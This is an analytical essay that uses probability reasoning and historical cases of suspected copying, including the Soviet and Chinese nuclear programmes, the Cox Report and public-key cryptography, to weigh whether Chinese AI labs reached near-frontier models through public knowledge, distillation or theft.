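Everyone in the field knows that a language model close to the American frontier is possible and valuable, and dozens of Chinese companies are trying to build one. The 2% or 3% rate of simultaneous discovery in ordinary research is therefore the wrong comparison. Potter's 38% is closer, but even that includes inventors who had no working example to show that their invention was possible.

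### What do rival inventors have in common?

All these counts treat a multiple as two people having the same idea independently, but few check how independent the people were. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds checked this in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers* (2020), using the patent interferences. They compared pairs of rival inventors with matched pairs who had not claimed the same invention, and found that the rivals were between 1.4 and 4 times as likely to live in the same local area. If inventors relied only on published papers and patents, which are just as easy to read from the other side of the country, it should make little difference where they lived. The most likely explanation is that people who live near one another also share unwritten knowledge, through conversations, mutual colleagues and changes of job.

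*The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) uses much better records of who had been in contact with whom. It covers 3GPP, the consortium that writes the technical standards for mobile phones, including 3G and 4G. Competing firms send engineers to its meetings to develop the standards together. The firms also race to patent any technique that a standard may require, because they can then charge other manufacturers for using it or use the patent in negotiations. Most of the engineers studied similar subjects at university, so differences in training are unlikely to explain much.

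Kang and Bekkers chose one working group on basic radio technology and collected the records of all 77 meetings it held between January 1999 and February 2010. The group met about every two months, for four or five days at a time, and 939 people from 53 firms took part. The researchers then gathered 14,510 American patent applications that firms had declared possibly essential to the standards.

Kang and Bekkers measured parallel invention in two ways. First, they used a language model specialised in patents to compare the claims (the sentences that define what a patent covers) of two applications and give the pair a similarity score, with 1 as the maximum. The 11,787 applications with suitable text make about 69.5 million pairs. Second, they counted two applications as identical inventions if a patent examiner had rejected one because the earlier one already contained the idea or made it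 obvious. Only about one pair in 10,000 passed this stricter test, and even these inventions may not be identical, since one invention can make another obvious without being the same.

The records also let them separate two kinds of contact. After a meeting, every participating firm could read the same documents and minutes, including the new problems the standard had to solve. So if two firms filed applications after the same meeting, both had that information to work from. For some of these pairs, the inventors had also attended the meeting and could have discussed their ideas.

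Both kinds of contact were associated with more parallel invention, and meeting in person had the larger effect. Shared documents raised the similarity score by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, while attending the same meeting raised it by 1.8 to 2.3 points. On the stricter measure, the effects were about 0.01 points for shared documents and 0.01 to 0.02 points for meeting in person.

The paper's abstract puts the effect of meeting in person at up to about fivefold, and its main text makes that effect 9 to 18 times as large as the effect of documents. It would be easy to conclude that engineers who meet are five times as likely to invent the same thing, but the results do not show that. The average similarity score was already 61%, so a rise of two points is small. The relative effect is larger on the stricter measure. If one pair in 10,000 normally passes the test, an extra 0.01 points doubles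 the rate and an extra 0.02 triples it. (The published effects have only one significant digit, so these multiples are very rough.)

It is also hard to know how much of the effect comes from the meetings themselves. A firm working on antennas will send its antenna specialist, and so will its competitors. Those specialists might have patented similar ideas even if they had stayed at home. Kang and Bekkers controlled for the date and for the patents' value and size, but not for their precise subject. They assumed that people at the same meeting had talked to one another. They could not see contacts between meetings, so they think the true effect of contact may be larger than the one they measured.

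### What happens when contact stops?

The opposite test is to cut people off from one another and see whether they still make the same discoveries. The First World War cut off scientists on opposing sides. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018), whose study Clancy describes, found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that international conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. The share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%.

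To see whether scientists on the two sides of the First World War still worked on similar topics, researchers translated the titles of scientific papers into English and measured statistically how similar their topics were. They compared each paper with the five most similar papers from countries on its own side and the five most similar from the enemy's. Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to German ones as to other American ones. During the war, the similarity between enemies' papers fell further each year. It stopped falling after the war, when journals began to arrive again, but it did not fully recover.

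Scientists seem to need a steady supply of one another's results to keep working on the same problems. The two sides started the war with the same journals, so their work should have stayed closer together if discoveries simply followed from the state of knowledge. The war itself may explain some of the drift, because governments on the two sides may have wanted different things from their scientists. Similar titles are also only a rough sign of similar discoveries.

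American and Soviet mathematicians were separated for longer, during the Cold War. Clancy draws on a 2012 study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, which describes how Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed whole areas of mathematics in Moscow that Americans worked on much less. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that mathematicians there had done a great deal of work on such problems. Still, American mathematics does not seem to have changed dramatically after the Soviet results arrived. Perhaps the most important ideas had already reached America, or Americans had found them independently.

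### How independent is independent enough?

Recorded simultaneous discoveries therefore usually rest on shared inputs. Some of these are public, and Li and colleagues build one into their method by counting papers as versions of the same breakthrough if they share their most-cited reference and go on to replace it. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for example, both started from Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper, which anyone in their field could read. Other inputs are informal but lawful, such as a talk at a standards meeting or a chat with a neighbour who works for a competitor.

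One group may also have seen another's unpublished work. Li and colleagues describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, and both pairs did reject the same published model. But Watson and Crick had also seen some of Franklin's unpublished results, so her contribution and theirs were not fully separate, even though they appear as two entries in the record.

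None of these studies measures how often this happens. Kang and Bekkers say they could not observe the theft of ideas, but they doubt it was common because firms that have to work together for decades have a reason not to steal from each other. Potter tried to leave out copies, but he generally accepted historians' descriptions of two inventors as independent. Some cases were impossible to settle. For instance, Werner von Siemens had access to a publication that described Fyodor Pirotsky's work on electric trams, but there seems to be no evidence of whether he used it.

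One case he does treat as a copy is vulcanised rubber, which Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed. Hancock apparently started work on his own process only after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out from it how Goodyear had treated it. He still had to develop a working process, and he did. If nobody had known about the sample, historians could easily have listed the two men as independent inventors.

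## How far does the number of successful labs shift the odds?

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote, "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." Hofer-Szabó quotes the line in *The Common Cause Principle*, along with one of Reichenbach's examples. When both lamps in a room go out suddenly, we check the fuse, because two bulbs seldom burn out at the same moment.

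Reichenbach called two events correlated if they happen together more often than they would if they were independent, that is, if P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). If neither event causes the other, he argued, some earlier event causes both. Once we know whether that earlier event happened, learning that one of the two events happened doesn't change the probability of the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to Reichenbach's example of a theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. The food is bad on one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance on other nights. The probability that both fall ill is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after bad food and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 otherwise, which makes it 64 times as probable if the food was bad. This number is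 the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another.

Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio of 64 gives odds of 64 to 9, or a probability of about 88% that the food was bad. There is still a 12% chance that the two actors fell ill separately on the same night, so Reichenbach's "must" is too strong for a single coincidence. If the pair fell ill together repeatedly, we could be confident of a shared cause, but the Chinese labs have caught up only once.

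An explanation can fit the evidence very well and still be improbable. The American philosopher Elliott Sober, who reformulated Reichenbach's principle using likelihood ratios, illustrates this in a lecture recorded by PBS Wisconsin. If gremlins were bowling in your attic, you would expect to hear noises, but hearing noises is hardly a reason to believe in gremlins. Similarly, a stolen copy of an American model's weights would explain a lab's sudden success very well, but we would need other evidence to judge whether anyone stole them.

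### When does a match mean little?

Biologists face a similar problem when two species share a trait that they might have inherited from a common ancestor. *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* (Sober and Steel, 2015) shows that a shared trait usually favours common ancestry, and that a rare trait is stronger evidence than a common one. If the ancestor lived recently and p is the probability that a species has the trait, the likelihood ratio is roughly 1/p. The ratio is about 100 for a trait found in one species in a hundred, but only about 1.1 for a trait found in nine out of ten.

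Charles Darwin thought useful traits were "almost valueless" for tracing descent. Whales and fish both have streamlined bodies, but they would probably have them whether or not they were related, because streamlining helps anything that swims. Sober and Steel find that Darwin was right about traits that natural selection pushes species towards, but wrong about useful traits that selection merely preserves, such as the genetic code.

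Every lab is working towards high benchmark scores, so two labs that both achieve them need not have copied anything. An odd mistake that appears in two models is stronger evidence of copying. *Ockham's Razors*, a set of seminar slides on Sober's book, makes the same point about two students' essays. A teacher wouldn't suspect plagiarism because both essays have paragraphs, but would have good reason to if both misspelled the same word in the same way.

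Two quantities can also rise together without any connection. In *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices, and the principle of the common cause*, Sober (2001) pointed out that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both been rising for centuries. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices and the Principle of the Common Cause*, reprints his illustrative figures for eight years. Both quantities are below their averages in the first four years and above them in the last four. If they were statistically independent, we would expect both to be above average in a quarter of the years, but both are above average in half of them.

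Sober took this as a counterexample to Reichenbach. Reichenbach's defenders reply that each year's sea level depends on the previous year's, so the eight years are not eight separate observations and do not establish a real correlation. On either view, we should not be impressed that several Chinese labs' scores rose over the same two years, since this would have happened if each lab had simply kept adding chips and experience.

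Some matches count against a shared source. In his lecture, Sober imagines a gene that makes it very hard to have children. If two people both carry it, they are less likely to be siblings, because parents with the gene would rarely have had two children. Sober and Steel construct a case in which a match between two species is about 13 times as probable under separate ancestry as under common ancestry. A stolen secret could work like Sober's gene, because a lab that had stolen one would have good reason to keep it from its Chinese competitors. Each further lab that succeeds would then make a single theft a worse explanation for all the successes together.

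We also learn very little from the fact that a hidden source *could* explain the labs' success. San Pedro describes a theorem by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues showing that we can always account for a finite set of correlations by adding hidden common causes to the model. Even strong evidence that a common cause exists does not settle what it is, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. The Chinese labs certainly share the published research, so we have to compare specific sources and work out how probable several successes would be under each.

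### Five successes out of six

Suppose six labs try to get near the frontier and at least five succeed. All the probabilities in this example are invented, to show how the reasoning works. If each lab has the same probability p of success, and one lab's luck does not affect another's, then

P(at least five of six) = 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

The first term is the probability that exactly five labs succeed (the 6 is there because any of the six could be the one that fails), and the second is the probability that all six do. If ripe knowledge gives each lab a 50% chance, the probability that at least five succeed is 6 × 0.5⁵ × 0.5 + 0.5⁶ = 0.094 + 0.016, or about 0.109. A hidden source that is open to all six labs and gives each the same 50% chance produces the same result.

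If there is no shared source of either kind and each lab has only a 5% chance, the probability falls to about 0.0000018. If only one lab has a stolen secret, giving it a 50% chance while the other five still have 5% each, the probability is about 0.000015. Nearly all of that probability comes from cases in which the lab with the secret succeeds and at least four of the others succeed despite their low odds.

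Finally, suppose every lab must steal the secret for itself and has a 30% chance of doing so. A lab's overall chance of success is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185, and the probability of at least five successes is about 0.0011.

| Explanation | Chance for each lab | Probability of at least five successes | Likelihood ratio in favour of ripe knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe knowledge | 50% | 0.109 | 1 |
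| Hidden source open to all six | 50% | 0.109 | 1 |
| Each lab must steal separately | 18.5% | 0.0011 | about 100 |
| One lab holds a stolen secret | 50% for one, 5% for the rest | 0.000015 | about 7,200 |
| No shared source | 5% | 0.0000018 | about 61,000 |

Someone who began with even odds between ripe knowledge and separate thefts should now think ripe knowledge about 100 times as probable. The five successes shouldn't change the odds between ripe knowledge and distillation, which any lab can attempt by opening accounts. The successes would be very surprising if the labs had no shared source, but they aren't evidence for one shared source over another.

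### How much depends on the invented numbers?

None of these explanations specifies probabilities. The claim that the labs stole secrets leaves open how often a theft succeeds and how much a stolen secret helps. In *Sober's Principle of Common Cause and The Problem of Comparing Incomplete Hypotheses*, Forster raised this difficulty against Sober's early work, since causal explanations typically don't specify the probabilities of their starting conditions. We can at least vary the numbers and see which conclusions still hold.

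The advantage of ripe knowledge over separate thefts can shrink a lot. If public knowledge gives each lab only a 20% chance of success, the probability of at least five successes out of six is 0.0016, only slightly higher than the 0.0011 for separate thefts. The advantage also shrinks if we consider MiniMax too far behind to count as a success. The probability of at least four successes is 0.34 under ripe knowledge and 0.013 under separate thefts, so the ratio between them drops from about 100 to 27.

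The tie between ripe knowledge and an open hidden source also depends on the example's numbers, which give each lab a 50% chance of success under both. A lab that learns from a rival's outputs as well as from public papers presumably does better than one that has only the papers. If the hidden source raises each lab's chance to 70%, the probability of at least five successes is 0.42, about four times the 0.109 under ripe knowledge. The count could therefore favour distillation a little, but by a factor of no more than about nine (1 ÷ 0.109), even if the hidden source made success certain for every lab.

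Theft becomes a better explanation if it is easier. If each lab has a 70% chance of stealing the secret instead of 30%, the probability that at least five of the six labs succeed is 0.027, about a quarter of the probability under ripe knowledge. A single theft that spreads explains the successes about as well. Suppose there is one attempt at theft, with the original 30% chance of success, and the stolen secret reaches all six labs, either because the thief shares it or because the others learn from a model the thief releases. The probability of at least five successes is then roughly 0.3 × 0.109 = 0.033, 30 times as high as when each lab has to steal the secret separately with a 30% chance.

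How far the number of successful labs shifts the odds depends on how hard it is for each additional lab to use the source. Many successes are evidence against a source that every lab must obtain for itself with difficulty and risk, such as a separate break-in at an American company. All the labs can easily use published papers, open-weight models, the answers of a commercial chatbot and stolen know-how that has already leaked to everyone, so their success is no evidence against these sources.

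### What would tell the explanations apart?

Better evidence would be a trait that is common in copied models and rare in others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model trained on an American model's outputs has a 0.4 probability of repeating a certain odd phrase, and that other models have a 0.02 probability. Finding the phrase in one lab's model would then give a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.02 = 20 in favour of copying. That would move even odds to 20 to 1, whereas five successes out of six left them unchanged.

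But people often post chatbots' answers online, and labs collect text from the web. Suppose a model trained on ordinary web text picks up the phrase this way with a probability of 0.3. The ratio is then only 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.3, and the phrase is almost worthless as evidence. The phrase in the suspect's model is the same in both cases, so we also have to look at models that we know did not copy to judge how strong the evidence is.

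This matters even more when several labs show the same mark, because the labs all use much the same web. If web text produces the phrase in one model, it will probably do so in the others, so multiplying the labs' ratios would overstate the evidence. Five labs with a ratio of 20 each, for example, would give 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

Suppose we are 90% sure that the web does not spread the phrase. Without copying, the probability of finding it in all five models is then 0.9 × 0.02⁵ + 0.1 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.00024. With copying, it is 0.4⁵, or about 0.010. The ratio is about 42, compared with 3.2 million if we were certain that the web did not spread the phrase. Almost all of the 0.00024 comes from the possibility that the web does spread it, even though we gave that only a 10% chance. An investigator who has found the phrase in four labs' models would therefore learn more by checking the web than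 by testing a fifth lab's model.

### What happened to the labs that failed?

The example assumed six labs, five of which succeeded. Real lists of Chinese labs tend to leave out the failures, because journalists and officials mostly name a lab once its models are good. According to *中国大模型简史03*, part of TMTPost's short history of Chinese language models, new models appeared so often from the spring of 2023 that people spoke of a "war of a hundred models". If a hundred labs had tried, each with a 5% chance of success and no shared source, the probability of five or more succeeding would have been 56%. In the six-lab example, it was less than one in 500,000.

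A hundred is surely too many, since plenty of those companies built small or specialised models and never aimed for the frontier. But nobody knows the right number, and it matters a great deal. Suppose thirty labs made a serious attempt and exactly five succeeded. If ripe knowledge had given each a 50% chance, we would expect about fifteen successes, and the probability of exactly five would be about 0.0001. A defender of ripe knowledge would have to lower the chance to around one in six, which raises that probability to 0.19. Separate thefts, with their 18.5% chance per lab, also give 0.19, so the ratio of 100 between the two explanations disappears.

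We can avoid this problem by counting successes in a group chosen before the results were known. The Chinese press chose such a group in 2024, when it began calling six promising start-ups the "six little tigers": Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. NetEase's *大模型“六小虎”，现在都活得咋样？* (2026), whose title roughly means "How are they all getting on now?", returned to the group in November 2026.

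These six labs have had very different results. Z.ai and Moonshot are near the frontier, it is unclear whether MiniMax is, and StepFun has no score on Epoch's index. 01.AI, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, stopped training very large models in early 2025 and turned to business products, many of them built on DeepSeek's models. Baichuan, whose founder Wang Xiaochuan had run the search engine Sogou, narrowed its work to medicine.

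That makes three successes out of six, or two if we leave out MiniMax. With the invented chances used earlier, exactly three successes are about 4.6 times as probable under ripe knowledge as under separate thefts, and two are about equally probable under both. Six start-ups are a very small sample, and this one leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both succeeded. Still, it suggests that the large ratio in the table is due in large part to looking only at labs that succeeded.

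The number of successful labs also depends on when we count. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, has worked on AI for more than a decade but had been quiet for a long time when it published results for a new model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, on 11 November 2026. Alibaba and Tencent released new models the same week, and TMTPost's headline, *BAT新旗舰杀回第一阵营，压力来到字节这边*, put all three companies back in the leading group. New companies also keep joining, and The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares three of them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to build language models from scratch.

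The failures could also help us judge the sources of capability. Baichuan and 01.AI could read the same papers as Moonshot and could have opened accounts with American companies too. So neither public knowledge nor access to an American chatbot is enough for success, and something else, perhaps money, chips or talent, must have made a difference.

Investigators who look for distillation only in successful labs will miss this. Suppose that five of thirty labs succeeded and that all five had distilled American models. If 20 of the 25 failures had distilled as well, that would be weak evidence that distillation helped, because five labs drawn at random from the thirty would all be distillers 37% of the time. If only five of the failures had distilled, it would happen 0.2% of the time, and we would have to take the connection seriously. (Even then, the labs that distil most might simply be the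 ones with the most money and the best engineers.)

### What if both sources helped?

A lab can both read the papers and distil, so neither explanation has to account for the labs' success alone. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives an example of two causes acting at once. Two commuters who do not know each other both tend to skip the eight o'clock train if it is full, and also if it has no dining car, so their choices match for both reasons. On days when the train is full, their choices still tend to match because of the dining car. Similarly, proof that the labs shared public knowledge would not rule out a hidden source, and proof of distillation would not show that public knowledge was unimportant. Benchmark scores cannot separate the two contributions, as SCSP acknowledges, because a score measures only the finished model's performance.

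If both public knowledge and distillation contributed, we need to know how much worse the labs would have done without distillation. Suppose that public knowledge alone gives each lab a 30% chance of success and distillation raises it to 50%. If distillation never spoils a lab's chances, then three out of every five labs that succeed with its help would have succeeded anyway. But the probability that at least five of six labs succeed rises tenfold, from 0.011 to 0.109. Someone could therefore believe both that most of the successful labs did not need American outputs and that so many would probably not have succeeded without them.

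A lab with a better model of its own and better engineers will get more out of distilling the same answers. Asking what percentage of a model's ability came from each source is therefore usually a mistake, like asking what percentage of a rectangle's area comes from its length.

Time is a better measure of how much the American outputs helped. Kimi K3 came out about four months behind the American frontier. If it would have been seven months behind without those outputs, they saved Moonshot about three months. If it would have been two years behind, they saved about 20 months, and public sources alone could not have brought the lab near the frontier. A lab could test this directly by training the same model twice, once with the American outputs and once without, but a lab that had broken a provider's terms to get them would have little reason to publish the results.

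## What did the records show in earlier cases of suspected copying?

Governments sometimes release the records of a secret project decades after outsiders have drawn conclusions about it, and historians can then check those conclusions. Historians have been able to do this, at least in part, for several cases in which more than one party reached the same secret goal. These cases are not a fair sample, because they leave out any theft that nobody discovered.

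### The Soviet atomic bomb

In September 1949 the US Air Force detected radioactivity that appeared to come from a Soviet atomic explosion. Max Perutz, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, recalled in the London Review of Books that the news stunned him and others. They had believed that Stalin first heard of the American bomb in the summer of 1945, and they could not understand how his scientists had managed it. But American intelligence had estimated in 1946 that the Soviet Union might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. The test came only a few months before that range began, so its date was weak evidence of spying.

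Much better evidence came in January 1950, when the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs signed a confession in London. Fuchs had worked from 1944 to 1946 at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) reports that by the end he understood the bomb's design completely. Other spies, including Ted Hall and David Greenglass, had also passed on information. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes the first Soviet bomb as a "Sovietized" copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The people who suspected theft were right, and the Soviet designers had used more than a few hints.

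It is harder to say how much the theft helped. The Independent's review of the standard history, David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), notes that the spies supplied in effect a running commentary on the American project, and that Soviet scientists were still far behind in 1944. For years the Soviet leaders made little use of the spies' reports. According to a KGB officer quoted by the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money on work with no future.

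Georgii Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, later said that the spies had saved one or two years at most. The project still had to make its own explosives, reactors and plutonium, he told the interviewer in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Hirsch and Mathews also give one or perhaps two years, and History Today cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. These figures are similar, but nobody can test how long the project would have taken without the spies, and Flerov had a reason to give them little credit. In the 1990s some former intelligence officers claimed that their information had been behind the Soviet success. This angered the scientists so much that they published the secret record. It showed how much they had worked out for themselves, though they admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid wrong approaches.

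### Five routes to the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy. Until 1950 Edward Teller's group at Los Alamos worked on a design later called the Classical Super. An atomic bomb was meant to ignite part of a cylinder of liquid deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen), and the reaction was meant to spread through the rest. Calculations in 1950 indicated that the fuel would lose heat faster than the reaction produced it. In 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found the design that works, in which the atomic bomb first compresses a separate capsule of fuel. Five countries eventually tested such a "staged" bomb.

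| Country | First atomic test | First staged hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2.2 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |

In 1952, before the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb, the physicist Hans Bethe wrote a secret history of the American programme to show that the spy Klaus Fuchs could not have given the design away. Fuchs had left in 1946, and Bethe argued that every important point of that year's programme had turned out to be wrong by 1950. He thought the successful design had come from a series of accidents, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Edward Teller replied that the old and new designs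 were closer than Bethe claimed, and that Fuchs had worked on an idea that later proved crucial.

Three years later the remarkable coincidence had happened, and anyone who accepted Bethe's reasoning had grounds to suspect a leak. Bethe himself came to suspect that the secret had leaked through fallout. Compressed fuel produces an extremely dense burst of neutrons, and heavy nuclei that absorb many of these neutrons turn into unusual isotopes. Scientists discovered einsteinium and fermium in the debris of the 1952 American test. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that competent Soviet scientists could have inferred from such debris that the fuel had been compressed, and that they would have needed about three years to build a bomb from this clue, but he said he could not prove it. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist, later proposed that the source was instead an unidentified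 spy at the laboratory. Historians called their case sketchy but worthy of investigation, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

The Soviet archives support neither theory. Wellerstein and Geist found that Fuchs had passed on very detailed accounts of the American work up to 1946, including his own scheme for using radiation to compress fuel. Soviet scientists therefore had part of the later design, but they spent years on a version of the Classical Super and on the Sloika ("layer cake"), a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which they tested in August 1953. Ordinary explosives could not compress it enough. The first record of the staged design is a short memo from January 1954 by Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov, with a sketch of a heavy box that has an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a Sloika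 at the other.

Wellerstein and Geist conclude that the staged bomb probably grew out of the Sloika, although they admit to inferring this from incomplete histories. They also found that Soviet scientists remained unsure whether the American bombs worked on the same principle, even after building their own. This counts against the fallout theory as well as the spy theory, since people who had worked out the principle from American debris would be unlikely to doubt that the Americans had used it. Wellerstein and Geist add that the security services would probably have claimed credit if they could, because this would have discredited Sakharov, who had become a dissident. That seems a good argument, since former intelligence officers did claim credit for the atomic bomb.

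The British may have learned the principle from fallout. Bethe recalled that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea by analysing debris from the Soviet test of 1955, which the Americans had given them for a second opinion. If Bethe remembered correctly, the British learned from a rival's bomb without stealing anything. The evidence is one man's memory of a conversation, though he was in a good position to know.

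The French received no debris from the Americans and took the longest. Pierre Billaud, who worked on the French bomb, later wrote that his colleague Michel Carayol had proposed the right design in 1967, but that the others did not see its importance until a British official, William Cook, hinted that the French already had the answer. On this account, the hint saved them a good deal of time even though it contained almost no physics.

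Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that China's speed was "a puzzle to which I have no solution". Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, has since reconstructed the work from Chinese memoirs, blogs and other publications. The designers started in 1963 with the Soviet layer cake. (How they got the model is still unclear. Moscow had agreed in 1957 to supply a sample of such a bomb, but broke its promises of help in 1959.) After about a year they decided that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb. In 1965 they simulated a scheme like the Classical Super, found that it would use more energy than it released, and returned to the layer cake because they had nothing better.

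They also looked for hints in the press. Staff borrowed every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945 from the Beijing library and found one useful sentence, which credited the bomb to a "brilliant idea" of Teller's without saying what the idea was. In the autumn of 1965, a programmer in Shanghai entered the wrong figure for the fuel, and the calculation showed an explosion of three megatons. The mistake drew the physicists' attention to the density of the fuel. Within weeks Yu Min, who led the group's theoretical work, had found how an atomic bomb could compress it.

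Zhang concludes that China succeeded "without foreign help". This is fair for Yu Min's breakthrough but too strong for the whole programme, which began with a Soviet design. Many of Zhang's sources are also participants' recollections, and participants would have had little reason to mention a spy. Still, it would be strange for people who had the answer to spend two years on designs that failed. Zhang notes that the atomic spy Fuchs may have discussed hydrogen bombs with a senior Chinese physicist in East Germany in July 1959, after his release from prison. If so, Zhang thinks Fuchs could have influenced one of the failed designs, which resembled the Classical Super.

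### How much does it help to know that something works?

All the later countries knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known. Bethe thought the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up. The Chinese physicists reached a similar result in 1965, but they knew that at least two countries had found a way, so they concluded that this design was wrong and tried another.

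We can put rough numbers on the difference. Suppose that a team starts out 50% sure that a working design exists, and that each serious attempt has a 20% chance of finding it if it does. After five failures, the probability that a design exists has dropped to 0.5 × 0.8⁵ ÷ (0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5), or about 25%, and the sixth attempt has only a 5% chance of success. A team that has seen a rival's test still gives its sixth attempt a 20% chance. Both teams know the same physics, but the second has four times as much reason to carry on. (These figures are invented, and real attempts also teach a team something.)

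Even a lack of publications can reveal a secret. In 1942 Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to The New York Review of Books' review of Holloway. Public statements also helped the Soviets. In October 1945 The Times reported that the physicist Marcus Oliphant had said it was now possible to build a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those used on Japan. According to Physics Today (1996), news of this kind unnerved the directors of the Soviet project.

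But this knowledge does not save every country the same amount of time. France also knew that the hydrogen bomb worked, but after its first atomic test it took almost four times as long as China to develop one. What a rival's success reveals also varies. The Chinese physicists noticed in magazine photographs that nuclear missiles were long cylinders, which suggested that the bomb inside was not a large sphere like the layer cake. Chinese AI companies can learn much more from an American model, without taking anything improperly, by trying it and seeing which tasks it can do.

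### The Cox Report on Chinese warheads

Between 1992 and 1996 China tested smaller nuclear warheads, and American analysts suspected that it had used stolen designs. The tests alone were weak evidence of theft. A warhead for a slender missile nose cone has to be small and narrow, and the physics is the same in both countries, so competent teams should arrive at rather similar designs.

In 1995 a volunteer gave the CIA a secret Chinese document dated 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anemic Arsenal Clouds China's Nuclear Threat*, it contained the size, weight and internal dimensions of the W-88, the smallest American warhead. The document was good evidence that classified information had reached China, because separate design work might well produce a similar warhead but would not produce another country's measurements. However, a US House committee under Christopher Cox later reported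 that Chinese intelligence had sent the volunteer, and nobody has established why China would want to reveal its spying.

The Cox Committee published its findings in May 1999. It accused China of stealing information on seven American warheads, which it said had put Chinese design information "on a par with our own". The intelligence agencies had reached a more cautious conclusion a month earlier. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) says that espionage "probably accelerated" the Chinese programme by helping designers to concentrate on promising approaches and avoid poor ones. But China had also learned from conferences, publications, foreign scientists, leaks to the press, declassified documents and its own research. The agencies had access to secret evidence and to weapons designers from three national laboratories, but they still concluded that the "relative contribution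 of each cannot be determined."

In December 1999 four specialists published a critique at Stanford, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). They objected that the committee had given no information tracing any Chinese weapon to an American source. They doubted that China could field a new design from stolen information without nuclear tests, which it had stopped in 1996. They also argued that the 1988 document, even if genuine, could show that China had classified information but not where the leak had occurred. The committee's former deputy staff director, Nicholas Rostow, replied that almost all its important findings rested on classified evidence. He may have been right, but outsiders could not check.

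The search for the spy focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information but never with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000, and the judge apologised to him. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the FBI had widened its inquiry to the Defense Department and its contractors. A separate panel under the former senator Warren Rudman had rejected both the claim that China had learned very little and the claim that it had nearly duplicated the W-88. In most of the cases the panel examined, the record supported "plausible inferences -- but not irrefutable proof".

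Later accounts from the Chinese side have not settled the matter. Stillman, who had met Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s, reported their claim that they had begun work on small warheads in the 1970s and succeeded only in September 1992, after years without adequate computers. He argued that China had worked independently in this case but that a Soviet spy had helped it in the earlier one. In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025), a history of all China's tests up to 1996, Hui Zhang uses new Chinese sources to argue that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some people had thought. This is better evidence of what China can build than of how it learned to build it.

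### Public-key cryptography

A close match can also be innocent. In older forms of encryption, the sender and recipient have to share a secret key before they can communicate. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps secret the key that unlocks it.

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in a 1970 paper that public-key encryption was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related way to agree on a key in 1974. The agency kept all this secret until December 1997. Meanwhile, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed his own scheme in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with essentially the same method as Williamson's. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found RSA,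 which is almost the same as Cocks's method.

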